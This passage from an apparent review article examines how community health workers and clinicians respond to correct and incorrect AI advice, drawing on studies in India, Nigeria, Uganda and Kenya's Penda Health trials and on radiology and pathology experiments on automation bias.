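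The paper's other errors are smaller. The text says over-reliance on the official version was higher in ambiguous situations, but the table shows it falling from 9.1% to 7.1%, which is one ASHA in each case. The text also says ASHAs followed 96.9% of correct peer stories in those situations. The table gives 93.8%, and 96.9% is the share for correct and wrong answers together. The paper also says each ASHA saw every version once, which would give 61 judgements per version, but the percentages imply 64 for two versions and 58 for the other two. These errors don't remove the main contrast, because the percentages in the table are consistent with each other and with the overall totals.

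A larger limitation is that the ASHAs only told a researcher what they would do about an imaginary case. They could not ask the chatbot a follow-up question or phone an ANM, and no family was waiting for them. In real work they might check the advice more, because a mistake would matter, or less, because they would be in a hurry. Some may also have said yes to please the researcher. That could have inflated the over-reliance figures for three of the versions, but it can't explain why ASHAs said no to 23 of the 25 wrong answers from the health department.

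The participants had also never seen this kind of chatbot before, and about half its answers were wrong. A real tool should be wrong far less often. Its users might then stop checking its answers, as people do with other reliable machines, or they might learn from experience which kinds of answer to doubt. Four judgements in one sitting can't show either change. The over-reliance rate of about 60% reasonably describes what these ASHAs said they would do with these mock-ups, but it is not an estimate of how often CHWs follow wrong advice in the field.

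### Would an official voice protect workers in a real tool?

There are several reasons to doubt that giving every chatbot for CHWs the voice of the health department would work.

The official version protected ASHAs on questions from their own curriculum, where they could compare a false guideline with the true one. CHWs also use chatbots for questions their training didn't cover. An ASHA with 20 years of experience described a Muslim woman who hesitated to be vaccinated during the Covid pandemic because of a rumour that Hindu nurses were adding something that caused infertility. The training handbook had no answer. If a chatbot gave wrong advice on such a question under the health department's emblem, the ASHA would have nothing to compare it with, and she might follow it because of the emblem.

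Even a worker who knows her training well could be misled, because health departments change their rules. The ASHA who accepted the false claim about the measles-rubella vaccine thought it might be an update, and she would have had even more reason to think so if the message had claimed to come from the department.

Some workers also start with more trust in officials. One new ASHA, who met her colleagues only once a month, said it was easier to go by departmental guidelines than by stories about women she didn't know. Wadhwa and colleagues noticed that younger and less experienced ASHAs tended to trust officials more, though the differences were not statistically significant.

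The effect could fade after a few weeks if ASHAs checked the official messages because the style was unusual in a chat. The researchers raise this possibility, but also the opposite one, that the official voice would gain authority as people got used to it, which could increase over-reliance.

An official voice would also be dishonest if the department had not approved the answers. An LLM can write a new answer to every question, so no department can read them all in advance. Each time the model made a mistake, the tool would attribute a false instruction to the government. ASHAs who discovered this might start to doubt genuine instructions too.

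As a compromise, Wadhwa and colleagues propose that the chatbot use a friendly voice while a worker is exploring a topic and switch to an official one, with the relevant guideline, when she is about to act. Questions about doses or referrals would trigger the switch. They also suggest combining the two voices in a message that describes what Radhika did and adds that the guidelines recommend the same. Neither design has been tested. The combined message is riskier, because a wrong answer would come with both a colleague's reassurance and the department's authority. The experiment doesn't show which would have the stronger effect.

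A better test would give workers wrong answers in the official style on topics they had not studied, and would run long enough for the style to become familiar. If ASHAs still rejected most of the mistakes, the style itself would be the reason. If they began to accept them, then their training probably protected them in Rajasthan, and the official style only reminded them to use it.

### What health workers expected before they had the tools

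Before LLM chatbots became common, researchers already worried that CHWs would rely too much on AI. For *It cannot do all of my work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, by phone in the summer of 2020. The ASHAs first watched a short video about an imaginary app, in which a CHW points her phone's camera at a sick baby, the app diagnoses pneumonia, and she gives the baby antibiotics. The video mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes.

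None of the 21 could say what artificial intelligence was, but 17 said they would trust the app. One said, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy." Only six said they would believe the app if it contradicted their own diagnosis. At least in these interviews, then, general trust in the app did not always mean deferring to it in a disagreement.

Most of the ASHAs were also confident that they could catch the app's errors. Fifteen said they would know from their training and experience when it was wrong, and only one considered that she might miss a mistake. Twelve said they would rerun the app if they suspected a result was wrong, two or three times if necessary. Some would repeat the test until the result matched their own judgment.

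Repeating the test can reinforce a worker's mistake. If her diagnosis is right, she only loses time, but if she is wrong and the app is right, she may keep scanning until a blurred picture produces the answer she expected, then treat that as confirmation. Repeating the test also does nothing about an error she hasn't noticed.

Okolo and colleagues doubted the ASHAs' confidence and thought it more likely that many would never challenge the app. The Rajasthan experiment later gave that view some support. Across the four versions, ASHAs rejected only 26 of the 63 wrong answers to routine questions, although their training had covered these topics. The comparison is loose because the two groups of ASHAs lived in different states and judged different kinds of tool. In later interviews, some of the same researchers found that CHWs often misread the explanations that came with an AI diagnosis.

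In the 2020 interviews, several ASHAs also assumed that an app able to diagnose pneumonia could diagnose other conditions, and they suggested cancer and complications of pregnancy. The Rajasthan experiment did not test for this problem. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) saw something similar with a chatbot meant only for practising conversations about family planning. After trying it, several of the 20 ASHAs in their study proposed asking it for clinical information or playing its voice to patients' relatives. Workers may therefore rely on a tool for questions its designers never checked it on, where its answers are more likely to be wrong.

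### Better answers in Lagos, but no count of mistakes

*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025), a Nigerian study, came closer to real use because the health workers typed their own questions into a working chatbot. Twelve doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos answered 15 questions that women had asked at a health outreach event about pregnancy, newborn babies, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. Each participant answered each question twice, once with their usual resources and once with ChatGPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. Four experienced clinicians then graded the 1,080 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones ChatGPT had helped with.

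With ChatGPT, the extension workers' median scores for completeness, empathy, fit with local conditions and overall quality rose from 3 to 4, matching the doctors' scores. Their median scores for accuracy and safety stayed at 4. The answers written with ChatGPT were about 60% longer and required a higher level of education to understand.

Moosa and colleagues also asked participants to rate the statement that they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Doctors averaged 2.67, nurses 2.25 and extension workers 1.50. Extension workers also agreed less strongly than doctors that they trusted their usual resources more than ChatGPT (2.17 compared with 3.50). Only one of the 12 had used ChatGPT for medical purposes before.

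This looks like a warning sign for automation bias, but the study didn't measure that bias. The extension workers may have had little reason to disagree because ChatGPT's answers were nearly all correct, or the doctors may have caught mistakes that the extension workers missed. The researchers graded only the final answers, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. They would also have had to grade ChatGPT's own answers and check which errors each participant copied. The four graders agreed with each other less about safety than about anything else they graded.

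Patients would probably not catch the errors either. Eight people without medical training compared pairs of answers, and in about 70% of their judgements they found the extension workers' answers more trustworthy when written with ChatGPT's help. This is usually an advantage, but if a worker passes on a wrong answer, the patient may be more likely to believe it than if the worker had written it without ChatGPT.

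The Lagos result also seems to conflict with the study in Kano, where the same type of worker followed only about a third of an LLM's recommendations. The tasks were very different, however. In Lagos, workers had not yet written an answer, so using ChatGPT's material saved them effort. In Kano, workers had already drafted a care plan, and following the LLM meant revising it. Workers may accept advice more readily when it replaces work they would otherwise have to do than when it corrects work they have already done, but neither study tested this.

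Another Nigerian project set out to study decisions more directly. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes an evaluation of an LLM-based voice assistant for community health extension workers. In earlier research in southern Nigeria, these workers did well when they could phone a doctor, and PATH wanted to find out whether an AI assistant could play a similar role without taking up doctors' time. The comparison leaves out a difference that matters for automation bias. A doctor can notice that a worker's account doesn't make sense and ask more questions, while an AI assistant may answer the question as the worker put it.

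The project aims to reduce unnecessary referrals, but a fall in referrals could also be misleading. If the assistant wrongly advised workers to keep sick people at home and they followed the advice, referrals would fall, and this would look like success unless someone examined the patients who stayed at home.

### Why agreement with an AI is not reliance on it

Programmes often report how frequently their AI and their workers agree. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes an AI system for monitoring illnesses that cause fever. In a pilot across four districts, its results agreed closely with the judgements of Village Health Teams, Uganda's community health workers. This suggests that the software can recognise the same cases that workers do, but it does not show whether workers would follow the software when it was wrong.

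High agreement between workers and the AI can have several causes. Both may be right, or both may make the same mistakes, such as assuming that every fever is malaria. If workers saw the AI's answer before giving their own, some may have copied it. Agreement can also be high by chance when one diagnosis is very common. If the AI and a worker each call 90% of fevers malaria, independently of each other, they will agree on 82% of cases, because both will call 81% malaria and neither will call 1% malaria.

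Two community health workers can agree with the same AI equally often but differ greatly in how often they agree with its wrong answers. Suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 children with fever, and each worker agrees with it about 90 of the 100. One worker might agree with all 90 correct answers and none of the 10 wrong ones, while the other agrees with 80 correct answers and all 10 wrong ones.

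| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement with the AI | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First worker** | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 100% |
| **Second worker** | 89 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 10% |

The first worker accepts every one of the AI's mistakes, while the second catches nine out of ten.

To measure reliance, a programme has to record the worker's answer before and after she sees the advice, and find out which answer was right. This last step is usually the hardest, because somebody has to examine the patient again or review the case. Malaria tests may be one of the easier places to start. Medic, which supports digital health systems in Kenya and Uganda, is working on AI to help frontline workers there interpret rapid malaria tests. A worker could record her own reading of the test, look at the AI's reading and then enter a final result. If an expert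 later checked a photograph of the same test, the programme could count how often workers replaced a correct reading with the AI's wrong one.

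## What happened when Kenyan clinics used AI advice?

Most of the results so far come from hypothetical cases or from advice that never reached a patient. Since 2024, clinicians at Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics open around the clock in and around Nairobi, have treated real patients with help from an LLM tool called AI Consult. These clinicians are clinical officers, not CHWs.

Researchers have evaluated the tool in a review of records from 2024, a comparison of nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025, and a randomised trial later that year. Officers with the newer version of the tool wrote better notes and, according to doctors who read the notes, made fewer errors. But officers ignored a lot of good advice and accepted some bad advice, and the trial showed no clear benefit to patients' health.

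### How AI Consult works

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024 as a button in the electronic patient record. Officers who wanted advice clicked it and chose a short summary, a longer consultation or a management plan, which OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote. From July to September 2024, officers clicked the button in 47% of patient consultations.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background and needs no click, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Whenever an officer finishes typing the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves to another part of the record, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, along with instructions that summarise clinical guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested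 action, in under three seconds on average.

| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | No concerns | A tick |
| **Yellow** | A moderate concern | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| **Red** | A safety-critical concern | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

Even after a red alert, the officer can leave the plan as it is.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A yellow alert from the AI tool flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

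Penda changed the design several times after testing it with officers. At first the software checked the notes only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that busy clinics rarely fill. Penda relaxed that rule because it feared officers would start ignoring all alerts, but it kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. It later added the green tick because officers who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming.

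### Harmful advice in the 2024 records

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed records from the button version in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. They randomly sampled visits in which officers had asked for the longest form of feedback. Kenyan doctors then compared the officer's first notes, the LLM's response and the final notes for 1,469 visits.

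The doctors rated 86% of the responses helpful. About 3% contained invented or misread information. In one, the LLM interpreted "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In others, it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%) and considered 37 of them a major concern. The most common problems were recommending an inappropriate medicine (54 responses) and failing to mention an important possible diagnosis (37). Officers appeared to adopt the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's quality team checked the patients' later records and found no resulting harm.

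Officers left their notes unchanged after 917 of the 1,469 LLM responses (62%). Many of the original plans were safe, so this figure alone doesn't show under-reliance. A more worrying finding is that in 362 visits, the first notes contained a risk and the LLM gave useful guidance, but the officer kept the original plan. The LLM's advice reduced or removed a risk in only 118 visits.

If those 118 and 362 visits are all the cases in which the LLM gave useful guidance about a risk, officers acted on about 25% of it. Agweyu and colleagues put the share at 22%, apparently because they also counted risky plans for which the LLM offered no useful guidance. If officers followed 58% of harmful advice and 25% of useful guidance, their calibrated trust would be about −34 percentage points, a lower score than if they had ignored the tool.

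### Does harmful advice in the notes prove that it caused the decision?

The negative score probably exaggerates how badly officers judged the advice. The LLM's input included the officers' notes, and some of its harmful responses only endorsed mistakes already in them. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases rated as major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as approving a wrong test or treatment already in the first notes.

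Suppose an officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, clicks the button, reads that the plan looks fine and leaves it unchanged. The final notes now match the harmful recommendation, even though the officer made the decision before seeing it. If the LLM had advised against the antibiotic and the officer had still kept it, that would have counted as rejecting good advice. An officer who never changed a plan could therefore appear both to follow harmful advice and to ignore useful advice, so some of the gap between 58% and 25% may reflect a habit of sticking with the first plan.

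The LLM can still do harm by approving a bad plan, because an officer with doubts might have looked the treatment up if the LLM had not agreed with it. The records can't show how often approval kept an officer from checking.

When the final notes contain something new that matches the LLM's advice, it is also unclear whether the advice caused the change. The doctors attributed a change to the LLM only if it matched the response and differed from the first notes, but the officer may have already planned the change and not yet typed it. There was no comparison group of officers working without the tool.

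The ratings and the sample add more uncertainty. Most records had only one reviewer, and one doctor raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. By September 2024, officers used the long form of feedback on its own in fewer than one in ten visits involving AI Consult, and some said they saved it for complex cases. The review may therefore describe harder cases than the tool normally dealt with.

The abstract contains an error that makes the tool look more effective. According to the abstract, the LLM's advice "fully mitigated" a risk in the first notes in 118 visits, or 12.1% of the visits in which officers changed their notes. According to the full results, the advice removed the risk completely in 67 visits and partly in 51. Officers changed their notes in 552 visits, so 12.1% is the share for the 67, and the share for all 118 is 21.4%. Harmful advice also appeared in 67 final notes, but those were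 from different visits and the matching number is a coincidence.

### Why officers skipped or doubted the advice

Interviews from the same clinics offer some reasons. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, spoke to 42 Penda staff, including 26 clinical officers, about the button version. They also analysed 258,106 visits and found that the share with AI advice rose from 4% to 47% in eight months.

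Many officers felt confident enough not to ask for advice, and often didn't click the button when a case looked familiar. Six people said they relied on the tool only for complex or unclear cases. But an officer might not notice a mistake in a familiar case. Njeri's patient, for example, looked like an ordinary baby with a cold. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that developers should look for alternatives to tools that give advice only when clinicians ask, and the second version of AI Consult is one such alternative.

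Another ten people said they used the tool occasionally, often to confirm a decision they had already made. That is risky if the LLM tends to approve mistakes in the notes, as it did in some of the worst cases in the record review.

Officers also had good reasons to doubt some answers. The LLM suggested medicines that were not sold in Kenya and tests the clinics rarely did, and its advice on fluids for dehydration differed slightly from the national protocol. It once classified Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, as an antibiotic. Agweyu and colleagues think that errors like these, though rare, made officers lose confidence in the LLM and ignore its good advice too.

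Some reasons were unrelated to the quality of the advice. The network was sometimes slow or down. Nine people thought the tool lengthened consultations, while 13 said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague.

Officers rated 31% of the responses in the software, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. But in the record review, which partly overlapped with this period, officers left their notes unchanged most of the time. A programme that relied on the ratings would have learned almost nothing about whether officers followed the advice, or whether they should have. Obong’o and colleagues did not study whether officers came to depend on the tool.

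### Getting officers to act on red alerts

Officers did not immediately start acting on the alerts when they became automatic. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to half its officers, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. The software also ran for the other half but showed them nothing, so Korom and colleagues could see which alerts those officers would have received.

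Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one check still red. At first it was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found that most were high quality, so they decided to push officers to respond.

Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real patients whose care had improved after an officer acted on a red alert. Penda told each officer their left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers, and it publicly recognised those who used the tool well. It also asked officers to type their notes during the visit, because some had been typing them later, when a warning about a medicine might arrive after the patient had collected it.

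The left-in-red rate fell to about 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't. The share of visits in which a first check was red also fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the alerts, with no similar fall in the other group. The officers who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the software flagged them, although the researchers in the later trial warn that relying on such tools for a long time could erode skills.

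To measure errors, 108 doctors from several countries, including 29 from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had seen the alerts. From March, when the coaching began, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In February the reductions were 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance. The coaching probably helped, but Penda also made the software faster and improved its instructions during February, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the coaching.

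Officers with the tool made one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages, these numbers imply that the doctors found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and a treatment error in about 57%. *Editor's Pick*, a short commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high error rates and the unusual way of measuring them may have inflated the benefit.

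The findings also call for caution because two doctors who read the same notes agreed only modestly about whether they contained an error. The doctors saw only the notes, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so the doctors may have given those officers credit for better documentation as well as better care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. The paper's headline total of 39,849 visits is slightly too high, since the two groups add up to 39,579.

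### What the colours miss

Penda's left-in-red rate penalizes an officer who correctly overrules a mistaken alert just as it penalizes one who ignores a correct alert. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down. An officer in that position would have to change a reasonable treatment to improve their score.

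The doctors' ratings suggest that this was more than an occasional problem:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| **Yellow** | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| **Green** | 20.5% | 33.6% |

These percentages include visits in which officers never saw the colour. Errors were much more common after red than after green. But the doctors found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where the diagnosis check ended in red. Some of those alerts may have been wrong, or the doctors may have missed the problem.

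The doctors found a treatment error in a third of visits in which the treatment check ended in green. An officer who takes the green tick as approval could stop looking for problems too early and make an error of omission. For choosing tests, the error rate was about 30% after each colour, so the colours did not help identify errors. Korom and colleagues did not measure whether a green tick made officers less careful.

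Penda's safety reports describe both missed warnings and failures to warn. In one visit, the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The infant died after the visit. The officer may never have seen the alerts, because they did not display reliably in the first weeks. In another visit, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative to a medicine that should not be used in the first three months of pregnancy. Reviewers found no case in which its advice had created a new danger, but there were only 12 reports, and staff could report only the problems they noticed.

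### Did patients do better?

The randomised trial began four days after this study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial itself added no incentives to follow the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to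 1.08). This result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

The raw percentages slightly favour working without AI while the adjusted result favours AI, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where more patients saw officers with AI, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the adjusted difference in odds, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with AI.

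The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect for software that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Many officers in the comparison group had probably also used the button version in 2024, and anything they learned from it would have made the groups more alike.

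Officers with AI wrote better notes, with 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear difference in several things officers did, including prescribing antibiotics for fever, prescribing malaria drugs and starting treatment for high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved small numbers. The software also let officers copy suggestions into the record, so the notes could have improved more than the care.

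Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in their abstract. Their evidence is that 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. They acknowledge in their discussion that the trial could not rule out rare serious harms. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool.

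### A thousand red alerts

The trial also provides the best evidence on how officers responded to good and bad advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered 716 of these decisions unjustified.

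That last figure might suggest that officers were obeying bad advice, but it mostly reflects the opposite. Counts in the paper's flow diagram show that officers had followed the alert fully in only 15 of the 716 unjustified decisions. They had followed it partly in 487 and rejected it in 214. The same diagram gives the responses to each kind of alert:

| Physicians' rating of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
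|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe and appropriate** | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| **Neutral** | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| **Unsafe or inappropriate** | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Officers followed at least part of 78% of the safe alerts and 60% of the unsafe ones, a calibrated trust of 18 percentage points. They fully followed 20% of the safe alerts and 21% of the unsafe ones, so by that measure they did not distinguish between the two. The first measure may understate officers' judgment, because someone who followed only the one sensible suggestion in an unsafe alert would still count as having followed it.

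The 60% comes from only 42 unsafe alerts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 74%. The figure is close to the 58% in the record review and the roughly 60% among ASHAs in Rajasthan, but this is not evidence of a general rule because the three measured different things. The Rajasthan figure is based on what ASHAs said they would do, the record review's on matches between advice and notes, and the trial's on officers who acted on any part of an alert.

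### Why the same officers followed bad advice and ignored good advice

Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur together because over-reliance is a share of the cases where the advice is wrong, and under-reliance is a share of the cases where it is right. An officer who acts on alerts when there is time and dismisses them when the waiting room is full will follow some bad advice on quiet days and reject some good advice on busy ones. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. A slow network, confidence in the original diagnosis and reluctance to reopen a discussion with the patient could have the same effect, because none of them depends on whether the alert is right.

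Officers also get little practice at spotting bad alerts when only about one in 24 is unsafe. They can easily check some alerts, such as a reminder that the temperature is missing, but judging advice to reconsider a diagnosis may require the knowledge they lacked when they made the mistake. The trial didn't record why officers accepted or rejected each alert, so these explanations are hypotheses.

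In absolute numbers, under-reliance was the larger problem. Officers rejected 206 safe alerts and followed 25 unsafe ones at least partly. If they had acted on every alert, they would have followed 206 more safe ones and 17 more unsafe ones, or about 12 safe alerts for each unsafe one. Penda's campaign to make officers respond would therefore make sense unless following a typical unsafe alert does more than about 12 times as much harm as following a typical safe one prevents.

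That condition may not always hold. An alert can be safe and appropriate without preventing any harm, such as a reminder to add detail to the notes. Njeri said the recommendations were helpful about half the time and the rest were seldom wrong. A single unsafe alert that led an officer to stop a vital medicine could outweigh dozens of reminders about documentation. The physicians rated how appropriate the alerts were, but the trial doesn't report how much harm each one caused or prevented.

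### What this means for community health workers

The Kenyan results are a reason to doubt that a CHW would reliably catch a tool's mistakes just because she makes the final decision. Clinical officers have three years of training and a laboratory nearby, and they still acted on some unsafe alerts. But we can't assume the trial's 60% and 22% error rates would apply to CHWs, who might do better or worse.

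Clinic workers and CHWs differ in how well they can check an alert. Njeri could listen to the baby's heart and decide whether the warning was right. A CHW who received the same alert on a home visit would probably have neither a stethoscope nor the training to use one, so she would have to refer the child or ignore the warning.

The timing of the advice may also matter. AI Consult, like the LLM in Kano, comments on plans that an officer has already written. Many chatbots for CHWs answer before the worker has decided what to do, so CHWs may ignore good advice less often and accept bad advice more often than the officers did.

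AI Consult also depends on detailed typed notes, a fast connection and a manager who can see what happened after each alert. In some cases in Penda's safety reports, the tool could not have helped because the officer had not recorded the important symptom.

Penda's coaching may be easier to copy than its record system. A CHW supervisor could discuss real alerts at monthly meetings and show each worker how often she responds to them. But if the supervisor counted only unresolved alerts, CHWs would soon learn to agree with the tool. The supervisor would also need to have a clinician review a sample of the alerts, and credit workers for rejecting incorrect ones.

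## Do experience and training protect against wrong advice?

Clinical officers in Kenya, who have three years of training, still acted on at least part of most unsafe alerts. In several experiments, more experienced clinicians followed wrong advice less often, but even specialists with over 15 years of practice accepted some of it. Whether AI training helps is less clear, because trials have tested doctors who had it without comparing them with doctors who had none. No published trial appears to have tested AI training for community health workers.

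### Radiologists and invented suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system.

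The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Highest possible over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

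The last column is derived from the one before it. A radiologist who rejected a wrong category could still choose another wrong one, so actual over-reliance may have been lower than the column shows.

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would have seen no benefit from experience. The very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023), rejected more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the correct ones. Their calibrated trust was at least 28 percentage points, while the inexperienced radiologists' may have been about zero.

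The size of the effect is uncertain. Only five radiologists were in the most experienced group, so its 45.5% comes from 60 readings. The AI's 30% error rate was much higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The percentages also compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. Some inexperienced radiologists may have needed the correct suggestion to reach 79.7%, so part of the fall may come from losing useful help.

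Experts can also make errors of omission, missing what a tool misses. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally see.

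### Are experienced clinicians more discerning or just more stubborn?

Experience could reduce over-reliance by helping experts recognise bad advice, or by leading them to give less weight to all advice, in which case they would also reject more good advice. The very experienced radiologists seemed to recognise bad advice. The results of a newer experiment with pathologists, doctors who examine tissue samples, fit either explanation.

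*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with predictions from a working AI model. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown put them under time pressure for half of the images. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

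To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far each expert's second estimate had moved towards the AI's prediction:

Reliance = distance from first to final estimate ÷ (distance from first to final estimate + distance from final estimate to AI prediction)

The reliance score is 0 if the expert kept the first estimate and 1 if the expert adopted the AI's number. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI prediction of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average score was 0.51.

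- **Experience:** reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. An expert with more than 15 years would therefore score about 0.18 lower than one with less than five, if their confidence was the same. Only two participants had less than five years.
- **Confidence without the AI:** experts who felt surer of their own estimates relied on the AI slightly less (0.03 for each point on a five-point scale), but the evidence was borderline.
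- **Confidence with the AI:** reliance rose by 0.08 for each point. This doesn't prove that confidence caused the reliance, since experts may have felt surer because they had settled on a number close to the AI's.
- **Time pressure:** average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown.

A lower score is not necessarily better, because moves towards good and bad predictions raise it equally. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists may also underuse accurate advice.

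The researchers counted harmful changes separately. One common kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side, and in another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the correct side. By this measure the changes did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were on average closer to the true percentages with the AI.

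The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, whereas over-reliance, as defined earlier, is a share of wrong advice. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line in at most half the assessments, the experts switched to at least 14% of its wrong answers. But some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number. Nobody repeated the task without the AI to measure how often estimates cross the line by chance.

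Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points versus 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. A ten-second timer is also a poor substitute for the pressure of a crowded clinic, which builds up over many patients.

Other evidence suggests that people with less training are more prone to automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those at the higher training level had far lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The residents worked from written descriptions, not images, and the researchers caution that such a large effect needs to be confirmed in a bigger group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of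 humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often.

### Twenty hours of AI training

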